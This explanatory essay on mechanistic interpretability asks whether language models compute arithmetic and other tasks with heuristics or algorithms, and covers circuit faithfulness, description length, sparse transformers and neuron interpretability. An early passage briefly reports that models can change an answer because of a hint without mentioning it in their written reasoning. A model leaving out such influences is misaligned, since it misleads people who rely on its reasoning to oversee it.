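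In another test, the paper prevented the model from attending to individual statements in its own text. In the two later versions, hiding statements about carries changed the model's later predictions more than hiding random statements did. The written carry therefore influences the calculation, whereas attempts to control the carry signal inside the model failed. But a changed prediction isn't necessarily a worse one, and writing out the steps raised the final version's accuracy by only about 6 percentage points. The paper also cites earlier evidence that models can change their answer because of a hint without mentioning it, so a chain of thought can be part of the computation and still leave out something important.

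### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematical proofs are the best evidence that a model can reach an exact result through fallible steps. In a proof-checking language such as Lean, a computer tests every step against fixed logical rules. If the proof passes, it is correct no matter how the model came up with each line.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version of the proof followed a day later (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026). Unchecked text can still contain small errors. That same month, OpenAI withdrew three of 722 new mathematics manuscripts over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). A checker that tests every step would reject a proof with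 such an error.

An exact result is therefore not evidence that the model runs an exact procedure in each forward pass. Heuristics inside the model also don't limit what it can achieve with written steps. Nikankin and colleagues suggested that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture, but they studied answers from a single pass. Their argument is much weaker for a model that can write, check and correct its work. Such a model still has to find good steps, because checking only rejects bad ones.

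### What the written steps leave unexplained

The eleven steps for 983 × 43 are a short explanation of how a model got 42,269, if it used them. A reader can check them without knowing anything about neurons, and can find the step where a wrong answer first went off. In Qwen3-8B's attempt at 62 × 79, the error is in the final sum, where the model wrote a 5 although the tens column adds up to 9. The text doesn't show why the model made this error or which other sums would cause it. To predict that, researchers have to explain how the model computes a single step, which involves the same heuristics and waves as before.

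A model that writes out its steps still has to choose each one. *First Heuristic Then Rational* (2024) reports that models rely more on shallow cues, such as words a fact shares with the question, early in a chain of reasoning, when the goal is still many steps away. If a question asks how many apples Ann has, a model might start with a fact about Ann's pears when it needs one about Bob's apples. As it gets closer to the answer, it more often picks the step that leads there. A transcript of a correct solution can hide the reliance on shallow cues, because a step looks equally sensible whether the model chose it for a good reason or because of a shared word.

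How much this matters depends on the task. In long multiplication, a few lines of instructions determine each step, so a researcher could write down the rule and test whether the model follows it. There is no comparable rule for finding a proof. The proof checker Lean can confirm that each line follows from earlier ones, but the model's choice of which line to try still depends on a process encoded in its weights.

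## Is the difference between many heuristics and one algorithm well defined?

A short procedure often looks the same as a bag of heuristics in a model's internal computation, though researchers who describe a model's method as a bag of heuristics assume the two would look different. All the neurons in a layer compute at once, and almost any program becomes many local checks when rewritten to run in parallel.

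### An adder made of 2,080 rules

Addition in binary, where every digit is 0 or 1, shows this well. The schoolbook method works there too, but it can be slow, because a carry may have to travel through all 64 places of a 64-bit number one at a time. A standard textbook circuit works out every carry at once instead. It relies on two checks for each place. A place generates a carry if both of its digits are 1, and it passes on a carry from the right if at least one of them is 1. Writing g for the first check and p for the second, and counting places from the right, the carry into place i is

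c(i) = OR over all j < i of [ g(j) AND p(j+1) AND … AND p(i−1) ]

A carry enters place i if some earlier place generates one and every place in between passes it on. For 5 + 3, or 0101 + 0011 in binary, the carry into place 4 depends on three terms.

| Where the carry starts | What the term checks | True for 0101 + 0011? |
|---|---|---|
| Place 3 | Both digits in place 3 are 1 | No |
| Place 2 | Both digits in place 2 are 1, and place 3 has a 1 | No |
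| Place 1 | Both digits in place 1 are 1, and places 2 and 3 each have a 1 | Yes |

One true term is enough, so place 4 receives a carry and the answer is binary 1000, or 8. For 64-bit numbers, the number of terms rises from 1 for the carry into place 2 to 64 for the carry into place 65. The one-line formula produces all 1 + 2 + … + 64 = 2,080 terms.

Suppose a network used one neuron for each term. A researcher would find 2,080 neurons that each respond to one pattern and push towards one carry, but no neuron that adds. Switching off a single neuron would often do very little. For example, the neuron for a carry that starts in place 20 and passes through the next ten places matters only when both digits in place 20 are 1 (a chance of 1 in 4), each of the next ten places has exactly one 1 (1 in 1,024), and no carry arrives from further right (about 1 in 2). Removing it would therefore spoil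 about one random addition in 8,000. This network would show most of the signs that Nikankin and colleagues took as evidence of a bag of heuristics, even though it runs an exact and very short algorithm.

The parallel adder also weakens one argument that Llama doesn't use an algorithm. Baeumel and colleagues found that the units circuit doesn't seem to pass on a carry. But in the parallel adder, the tens place computes its carry directly from the original digits, so copying only the part that produces the units digit wouldn't pass on a carry either.

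### Generating the rules from a shorter rule

A commenter on the 2024 Othello project's report used this adder to make the same point about Othello-GPT, and suggested borrowing a test from circuit complexity, the study of computation by fixed networks of logic gates. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a 64-bit adder can't add 65-bit numbers. Solving a problem for inputs of every size takes a family of circuits, C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, and the basic definition doesn't require the members to resemble each other.

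That freedom lets circuit families compute functions that no algorithm can. Suppose all computer programs are numbered, and the circuit for size n outputs 1 if program n eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. Each circuit is trivial, because it always gives the same output. But no algorithm could build the whole family, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a program stops.

A uniform family excludes such cases by requiring one program that produces Cₙ when given n. In *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow adds that this program should be easy to run. Under the commenter's proposal, an algorithm is one finite description that specifies a fast parallel circuit for every input size, and a set of heuristics counts as an algorithm if a short rule generates the set.

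The legal-move patterns in Othello pass this test, because the definition of a legal move generates all 1,036 of them. With only the board size changed, the same definition generates 360 patterns on a six-by-six board and 2,256 on a ten-by-ten board.

For a network with a fixed input size, however, the formal test excludes nothing. Othello-GPT plays on one size of board, and any single circuit belongs to some uniform family, since a program can store that circuit and output a dummy circuit for every other size. Researchers can still ask whether a generating rule plus a list of exceptions is much shorter than the list of heuristics. Finding such a rule would show that the heuristics have a compact description, but failing to find one would leave the question open, because no general method can find the shortest description of an arbitrary object. For example, networks trained on modular multiplication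 seemed to have no pattern until someone ordered the numbers by their exponents.

The generating rule also has to take little compute to run. A commenter on Fortnow's post points out that training is itself a uniform procedure, because one program could train a network for any input size, but that training a larger model takes far more work than extending a multiplication circuit to longer numbers. For example, Othello-GPT learned from random legal games, so a short program could generate such games and train the network on them. That program would generate every neuron, but it wouldn't be a satisfying explanation of how the network finds legal moves, because using it means repeating the training.

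Fortnow treats trained weights as nonuniform circuits produced by a long computation done in advance. Another commenter objects that nonuniformity is interesting only if the circuits behave very differently at different sizes. So even people who use the concept professionally disagree about how well it applies to trained networks.

### The claim that heuristics are all there is

If a short algorithm can consist of heuristics, every network might be a bag of them. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer Sodium (2024), defends a version of this view called the heuristics hypothesis. Sodium defines a heuristic as a local, simple and interpretable function learned from training data, such as a logical operation or a lookup. In this account, each layer contains many heuristics, later layers use their outputs, and a network generalises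 when it combines heuristics in ways that did not occur in training.

According to the hypothesis, heuristics carry out any planning or searching a model does, and researchers should study heuristics directly instead of cataloguing features. Sodium guesses that a single forward pass might break down into between a thousand and a million heuristics. Sodium also makes a bolder claim, with less confidence, that learning and combining more heuristics is enough to reach general intelligence.

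Sodium acknowledges that the hypothesis's main weakness is that anything can be split into heuristics if there is no limit on their number, which makes the hypothesis consistent with every possible finding. Sodium replies that the hypothesis also includes a claim that could turn out false, which is that people will be able to understand the individual heuristics.

In the comments on *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, one reader answers that this further claim doesn't follow from the definition, since a computer built from billions of logic gates is close to incomprehensible even though anyone can understand a single gate. The reader suggests limits that would give the hypothesis content. For example, each heuristic might depend on fewer than five others below it and influence fewer than five above it, and the model might have fewer than 50 layers of heuristics.

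Trying these limits on three adders shows what they measure.

| 64-bit adder | Most inputs to one part | Layers | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook, one carry after another | 3 | At least 64 | No, too many layers |
| All carries at once | 64 | A few | No, too many inputs |
| Neighbouring blocks combined in pairs | 2 blocks | About 8 | Yes |

The third adder works like the pairwise method for tracking shuffled cups. It is as compact an algorithm as the other two, but only it would count as a bag of heuristics. Limits of this kind make the hypothesis testable, but they test whether a computation is shallow and sparsely connected, not whether it has a short description.

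Another exchange in the same comments is about shift ciphers. Models that write out their steps do worse with larger shifts, which one commenter takes as evidence of a noisy algorithm. Sodium suggests that the model instead uses separate heuristics, such as one that turns a into b and another that turns b into c, and can chain only a limited number of them. Sodium concedes that such a set might meet the commenter's definition of an algorithm. The two accounts describe nearly the same mechanism, but Sodium uses "heuristic" for the individual rules, while the cipher evidence is about how the whole set behaves.

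Sodium's account predicts that the model has separate parts for separate letters. A model that represented the alphabet as a circle and rotated it would have no such parts. Accuracy scores can't show whether these parts exist.

### Simple rules are easier to find

Sodium also warns of a streetlight effect. Simple rules are easier to recover than complicated structures, so researchers would find more of them even if models used both equally. Suppose half of a model's relevant parts follow simple rules and half belong to computations spread over many neurons. If a method detects 90% of the first half and 10% of the second, 90% of the parts it finds will follow simple rules.

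Several methods in this field are built to favor short rules. Nikankin and colleagues used a hand-made list of patterns, and Singh and colleagues fitted four-question decision trees to Othello-GPT. A neuron that follows a longer rule is left unexplained, so it counts as evidence for neither heuristics nor an algorithm.

The bias can also favour algorithms, because researchers find familiar mathematics more easily. They recognise trigonometry in modular addition because they know the identities, and Gurnee and colleagues say their geometric method suits quantities that a researcher can name and vary. Researchers are most likely to miss computations whose individual parts are complicated and whose overall structure is unfamiliar, and nobody knows what share of a language model's computation these make up.

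### Four possible criteria

Researchers use four criteria to distinguish an algorithm from a collection of heuristics, often without stating which one they are using. One is a short generating rule. Another is whether the model stays correct beyond the range it trained on. A third is whether it uses the same parts for different cases, which Sun and colleagues examined by comparing attention heads across numbers of different lengths.

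The remaining criterion is a match with a high-level causal model. A researcher writes a small program with intermediate variables, such as a carry, and specifies which part of the network stands for each variable. The researcher then changes a variable in the program, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether both give the same output. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of changes for which the outputs match.

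| Criterion | Addition in language models | Line-breaking | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short generating rule | Partly: a few waves produce many rules, but not multiples of 13 | For comparing count and width, but not for the counting heads | For legal moves; none known for who owns a square |
| Correct beyond the trained range | Accuracy falls on longer numbers | Unclear; a helix fitted up to 150 characters fits poorly up to 300 | Yes for boards unreachable in play; it can't take larger boards |
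| Parts shared across cases | Across symbols, words and code; less across lengths | The same rotation serves every width | Mostly separate neurons for each square |
| Match with a causal model | Digit swaps often work; carry tests fail | Replacing the count changes the prediction as expected | Editing the board works; one account of turning discs failed |

None of the three systems meets every criterion or fails every one, and the criteria can classify the same computation differently. A short rule generates the legal-move neurons in Othello, but those neurons share few parts. The same is true of the parallel adder, where no carry term is used for two different places. A 64-bit version also cannot add longer numbers. Someone who judged by shared parts or by the range of inputs handled would therefore reject the adder, even though it is an exact algorithm.

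Causal matching depends heavily on what counts as a part of the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that matching becomes vacuous if researchers may use any mapping, however complicated, between activity and variables, because a powerful enough mapping can do the computation itself. Requiring each variable to lie along a few directions avoids this, but it assumes that models store information that way. Another problem is that most entries in the table are incomplete explanations. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), these are hard to reason about with causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, because it gives a yes-or-no result.

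### When two accounts can both be true

Some of these disagreements disappear once we sort the accounts by level. In the 1970s, David Marr and Tomaso Poggio argued that systems such as the visual system need to be explained at several levels. In Marr's later and best-known version, one level describes what a system computes, a second describes the representations and steps it uses, and a third describes the physical parts that implement them. For the adder, these are the sum, the rule for carries, and the 2,080 terms. All three descriptions are true, and finding the terms doesn't show that the adder lacks the rule. Similarly, each neuron in the Pizza networks fires for certain sums, and the neurons together approximate an integral.

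Two accounts conflict when they describe the same behaviour at the same level but disagree about the computation. The accounts based on smooth waves and on separate digit circuits conflict in this sense, because they predict different answers when someone inserts a last digit of 9 into a problem whose answer is 571.

Even then, the evidence may fit more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could build XOR from simpler gates in several ways, such as checking for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

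The researchers tested every subset of the network and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. When they interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms fitted with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, in a total of 159 placements across the two.

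A single neuron can have more than one correct reading. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if we count activity above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we set the cut-off at 1.5. This choice affects how we must read every neuron after it, which is how one network comes to have so many readings.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, which suggests that networks with less spare capacity allow fewer rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones. Preferring simpler explanations did not narrow them to one.

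These are toy tasks, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation can fit them all more easily than it could fit the 45,451 problems that an explanation of Llama's subtraction has to cover. But studies of language models report a milder form of the same problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took small groups of neurons from models in three families and tested every subset of each group on ordinary questions. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

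The circuit found also depends on choices made during the analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices and obtained circuits that were not functionally interchangeable, so they can't all be complete accounts of the algorithm. It contrasts this with earlier work in which changing a task's inputs produced circuits that looked different but carried out the same computation, so they can all be right about the algorithm.

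A successful intervention is therefore stronger evidence that a circuit can produce the behaviour than that it is the circuit that does produce it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists inferring the second claim from the first among the field's common overstatements. Patching also rests on assumptions that researchers seldom write down. According to *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), it assumes that the chosen parts include every causal pathway and that the patch doesn't activate a parallel circuit that is normally inactive.

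Whether it matters that a model can have several explanations depends on what the explanations are for. Someone who wants to predict or control the model can accept them all if they all work. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. Sodium also accepts multiple explanations, as long as each is faithful, complete, minimal and comprehensible. But someone who wants to know whether the model "really" uses an algorithm needs more than this, and current methods may not provide it.

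### A difference of degree

The distinction between many heuristics and one algorithm is best treated as a difference of degree, measured by description length, which is the number of symbols needed to state an explanation and its exceptions. The most important factor is how that length grows as the task covers more cases.

| Bits in each number | Table of all answers | Carry terms | Generating rule |
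|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 65,536 entries | 36 | One line |
| 64 | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ entries | 2,080 | The same line |
| 128 | About 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ entries | 8,256 | The same line |

Description length depends on the language of the description, which is a known weakness. The formula for carries is short only in a language that already has AND and OR. Switching to another general-purpose language adds at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two, so the choice of language matters little for a task with millions of cases but a lot for a task with four, such as XOR. The complete table for XOR is about as short as any procedure for computing it, so asking whether a network computes XOR with heuristics or an algorithm has no useful answer.

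For larger tasks, the more compactly a mechanism can be described, the better researchers can predict the parts they haven't examined. Someone who had seen only the adder's 528 terms for carries out of the first 32 places could write down the other 1,552 without looking inside the network. Knowing how a model stores 25 state capitals would not let them do the same for the other 25. Researchers could test any list of heuristics this way by hiding half of it, finding the shortest rule for the visible half, and checking whether that rule predicts the hidden half.

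Othello-GPT's rule for A4, which pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards the player who has just moved there, is a good candidate for replacement by a more general rule. Othello is unchanged by a half-turn of the board or a reflection in either diagonal, so a short rule that generated this heuristic should also generate versions for D1, E8 and H5. The D1 version would check that D2 and D3 are occupied and push D2, D3 and D4. If the network has all four versions, with similar strengths and similar mistakes, one rule can describe them all. This would not prove that the network stores a general rule, because training could have found each version separately. If the other versions are missing or work differently, the explanation needs a separate rule for each square.

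## How many parts does a faithful explanation of one behaviour need?

Researchers can shorten an explanation by finding a general rule or by leaving out the parts of the network that hardly matter. They do the second when they build a circuit from the k parts with the largest causal effects. They can then measure the circuit's faithfulness for many values of k. Faithfulness generally rises with k, and the number of parts the behaviour "needs" is the smallest k at which faithfulness passes a chosen threshold.

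Kantamneni and Tegmark did this in several ways for GPT-J's two-digit additions.

| Parts | Number needed | Chosen from | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 17 | 448 | 80% of the effect of patching every head |
| MLP layers | 11 | 28 | 95% of the effect of patching every MLP layer |
| Neurons | 4,587 | about 450,000 | 80% of prompts solved |
| Neurons, direct effect on the answer only | about 700 | 4,587 | 80% of the group's direct effect |

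All four numbers describe the same behaviour in the same model. The count also depends on the measure of success. Ablating some of the neurons raised the right answer's logit on average but lowered accuracy. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that a few prompts gained a lot and the others gained nothing. They set their threshold by accuracy, and a threshold based on logits would have given a different count.

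Ranking parts one at a time can also miss the smallest set that explains the behaviour. Suppose two neurons supply the same cue and either is enough. Removing only one changes nothing, so both rank near the bottom and the circuit may leave out both. Testing every set would avoid the problem, but even the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, can form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets.

### One circuit, many scores

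The most studied circuit in a language model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the indirect object, "Mary". Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small does this with 26 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from that name, and a third group copies the remaining name. When the outputs of all other heads were fixed at their averages, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's difference between the logits of the two names.

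*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* scores the same circuit again with small changes to the procedure.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between parts instead of whole parts | Much higher, with a median well over 100% in one version |
| Use activity from another prompt instead of an average | Lower, though the difference was clear only for whole parts |
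| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more sentences to get the replacement values | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The last change is purely arithmetic. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The circuit's average logit difference is 89% of the model's, but its scores on the separate prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 138%.

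Scores also varied widely between prompts. The circuit did better when the repeated name came first in the sentence, and on some prompts its score reached tens of thousands of percent. A score near 100% can therefore average out large errors in both directions. According to the paper, Wang and colleagues might have included different connections if they had used another procedure.

The paper also tests tiny transformers whose algorithm is known because a compiler produced their weights from a program. One of them computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections matters only because it carries information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection if the test sets its activity to zero, which destroys the information, but not if the test swaps in activity from another input, which leaves the information intact.

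The replacement values therefore determine what the circuit has to explain. GPT-2 has to predict both that a name comes next and which name it is. If the replacement values come from similar sentences, the ablated parts still carry the information that a name comes next, and the circuit only has to choose between the two names. If the values are zeros, the circuit must also include the parts that predict that a name comes next.

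### Neurons, coordinates and connections

The choice of unit can change the count far more than the choice of replacement. In the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues compared circuits whose units were neuron activations with circuits whose units were coordinates of the vector each layer writes. For subject-verb agreement, the neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller. One likely reason is that each neuron writes to thousands of coordinates, so a short list of neurons becomes a long list of coordinates. Their figure of about 200 neurons also depended on a newer way of estimating causal effects, since the older method needed more neurons for the same faithfulness.

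Counting neurons leaves out how they affect one another. In another test, Arora and colleagues kept up to 1,000 neurons and removed the weakest connections between them. They needed about 100,000 connections to get faithfulness above 80%, which is too many for a diagram to be of much use to a reader.

Readable diagrams usually show much less than the full circuit. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons. The researchers then picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

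### Which counts can we compare?

The counts below come from studies discussed so far. Their standards differ as much as their units.

| Behaviour and model | Count | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 26 attention heads | 87% of the logit difference |
| Subject-verb agreement, Llama 3.1 8B | About 200 neurons | Faithfulness close to 1 |
| One arithmetic operation, Llama3-8B | 3,200 neurons | High faithfulness, based on a ratio of logits |
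| Two-digit addition, GPT-J | 4,587 neurons | 80% of prompts solved |
| Legal moves, Othello-GPT | 610 neurons | Each matches its patterns with an F1 above 0.99 |
| Character count, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10 dictionary features | Each responds to a range of counts |

The last two rows don't measure how many parts are enough for the behaviour. The 610 Othello neurons passed a labelling test, but nobody has shown that the model can find legal moves with those neurons alone. The ten features represent the character count, but they don't include the attention heads that compute it or the heads that compare it with the line width.

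The two arithmetic rows are the easiest to compare, because both are counts of neurons at the final position, with the others replaced by averages. Even so, the lower number for Llama doesn't show that Llama has a simpler method. Nikankin and colleagues ablated neurons only in the later half of Llama's layers, so the count leaves out about 229,000 neurons in the earlier half, which ran normally. A separate test suggests that the first layer, at least, needs only about 1% of its neurons. GPT-J's count covers all layers, and GPT-J was tested on additions with smaller numbers and a different prompt.

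An explanation can need very few parts if more of the model is left running normally. For example, Llama-3.1-8B could still do most plain additions with only 28 of the neurons in layer 18, but all its other layers were working.

A small circuit also means little without a baseline. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, so standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Similarly, probes, dictionaries and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. For a circuit, one test would be to run the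 same search on an untrained network and see whether it finds an equally neat circuit.

### From a count to a length

A part can take one line to describe or a hundred, so a count isn't yet a length. A full description of a behaviour has the length

rule + parameters + exceptions

For GPT-J's addition, the rule is the wave formula for a neuron's input, which fits on one line. Each neuron has its own 27 parameters. For each of a, b and a + b, there is one number for the straight-line term and two for each of the four waves. We can compare the total with the input weights of the same neurons:

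parameters: 4,587 × 27 = 123,849

input weights: 4,587 × 4,096 = 18,788,352

The formula is about 150 times shorter, but with the fitted inputs the model solves about 60% of the prompts instead of 80%.

The saving shrinks if we include the neurons' output weights. Each neuron has 4,096 of these, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found no comparably short formula for them. The answers that a neuron promotes tend to repeat with the same period as its input, but simple waves fit the pattern poorly. If we list the output weights in full, the description has 18.9 million numbers instead of 37.6 million, a saving of only about half.

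The comparison with input weights also favours the wave account, because those weights work on any text, while the fitted parameters cover only additions of numbers up to 99. There are 10,000 such problems, so a table of GPT-J's answers would be much shorter than a list of 123,849 parameters. The wave account is therefore a poor summary of GPT-J's answers, but it is useful as a description of how the model produces them. It would be more useful if the same parameters also predicted the neurons' behaviour on other tasks.

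Exceptions add little to the length here. At 16 bits per parameter, the parameters take about 2 million bits, and specifying which neurons they belong to takes about 37,000 more. Suppose the explanation mispredicts GPT-J's answer on 4,000 of the 10,000 problems. Listing each of these problems with GPT-J's actual answer takes about 21 bits, or 84,000 bits in all. Making the explanation fully accurate therefore lengthens it by only about 4%, even though it failed on 40% of the problems. On a small task, a list of exceptions can make almost any explanation look exact, which is a good reason to report the exceptions separately.

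### Why every count is an upper bound

The description of GPT-J's neurons can be shortened further, from 27 parameters per neuron to 23, without changing its predictions. The formula doesn't need a separate linear term for a + b, because the linear terms for a and b already cover it. Each of the three waves of period 2 takes only two values on whole numbers, so one number can replace its strength and offset.

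Published counts are all upper bounds on the number of parts needed. Keeping 4,587 neurons is enough to pass the threshold, but a different set of 3,000 might also be enough, or a formula with five parameters might fit the neurons equally well. Proving a lower bound requires ruling out every smaller alternative. Researchers can check all the circuits in a network with a handful of neurons, as in the XOR experiment, but not in a language model.

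Proving that a description is the shortest possible is even harder. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that for any consistent, fixed system of proof, there is a length beyond which the system can't prove that a particular object needs a description that long. Nearly all objects need descriptions longer than this limit. So even if a model's method has no short description, we may be unable to prove it.

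Lower bounds are easier to prove for a collection of tasks than for a single task. There are 50! ways to pair 50 states with 50 capitals, and telling them apart takes at least 214 bits. Most of these pairings therefore have no description much shorter than 214 bits. But the bound doesn't apply to any particular pairing, and the real one has some regularities. For example, the names Oklahoma City and Indianapolis contain the names of their states.

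If many people search for a shorter explanation and fail, that is some evidence that none exists. The evidence is stronger if they searched hard and used tools that could have found one.

### Training networks with fewer connections

Another way to get short explanations is to train a different kind of network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

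The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance, adjusting the whole set of parts together rather than ranking them. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code about equally well.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a part reads from or writes to the running vector. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. The model still did the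 task when Gao and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit, and it did much worse when they ablated only the circuit.

A small circuit can still implement a heuristic. In another task, the model had to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Its circuit has seven nodes and four connections. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. With two open brackets among ten tokens, the average is 0.2, but with two among 40 it is 0.05, lower than the 0.1 for a single bracket among ten. The circuit should therefore fail on long nested lists, and the full model did fail on them. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The four-connection description was enough to predict a new failure, although the method it describes is wrong on many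 inputs.

Gao and colleagues say these networks are extremely inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match the best models. The researchers also have trouble keeping the circuits interpretable in networks with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with layers that translate between the two, so that the sparse model could help explain the ordinary one.

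A sparse network can also need a long description, because the description has to give the position of each nonzero weight as well as its value. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, each position takes about 11 bits. Making the network larger with the same number of nonzero weights improved both its predictions and its interpretability, but each time its size doubles, the description grows by about one bit per nonzero weight.

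*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually. The same isn't true of Pythia-70m, an ordinary model that the paper uses for comparison.

### Shorter descriptions of ordinary networks

Parameter decomposition looks for simple parts in the weights of a trained network. In 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed a version that splits the weights into components that add up to the original weights. It favours simple components and tries to use only a few of them for any one input. A component can span several layers, so it can represent a whole mechanism that a list of neurons would break up. They tested the method on toy models with known mechanisms.

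Description length can also guide the choice of a dictionary. A description has to specify which features are active and how strong each one is, and identifying the active features takes more bits when the dictionary is larger. A description with few active features can therefore still be long.

| Entries in the dictionary | Active features | Bits per feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 50 | 14 + 8 | 1,100 bits |
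| 1,048,576 | 40 | 20 + 8 | 1,120 bits |

The second dictionary uses fewer features, but its description is slightly longer. In 2024, Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed choosing dictionaries by this kind of total. The criterion penalises dictionaries that split one concept into ever narrower features. But on its own, it measures how briefly someone can describe the model's activity on each input and leaves out what later layers do with that activity.

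### Do most neurons have one job?

Ordinary neurons may be easier to describe than researchers had thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either a neuron's positive activations or its negative ones. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models.

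A single job in this sense can still need a long description. During training, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" as well, and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains why the neuron responds to all three patterns, but predicting when it fires still requires listing them all. Cammarata says the percentages come from preliminary audits and depend on how many weak activations to include and what counts as one thing.

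Looking at a neuron's output can make its description shorter. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron promotes "John" in both cases, since the tool is called John the Ripper. In the study's samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. The study also found that changing a single neuron rarely makes a model get a fact wrong. It usually takes changes to many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap therefore describe facts as distributed but readable, which makes each part easier to understand but doesn't reduce the number of parts.

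*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests how much someone can predict from a neuron's description in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of many "expert" groups of neurons. Given only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This achieved 73% of the maximum possible repair to the damage caused by removing the neuron. The descriptions therefore capture much of what a neuron does when it is strongly active, but predicting an exact sum still requires the neuron's activation strength on each input.

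### From one behaviour to many

If every behaviour needed its own neurons, a full explanation would soon require more neurons than the network has. In Llama3-8B, however, arithmetic operations seem to share many neurons. Each of the four operations needs 3,200, and two operations share about 2,240 of these on average. If every pair overlaps this much, all four together need between 4,200 and 6,100 neurons, compared with 12,800 if they shared none.

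Each new operation would then add at most about 960 neurons. At that rate, fewer than 240 tasks would use up all 229,000 neurons in the later half of the network. A language model does far more tasks than that, so many neurons must take part in several. In the sparse networks, for example, the main parts of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and closing strings uses only nine of them.

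The number of neurons in use also grows with model size. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at every token and raised the model's prediction error (loss) by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a LessWrong post by the group inneratom-ai (2026), allowed the same rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
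|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
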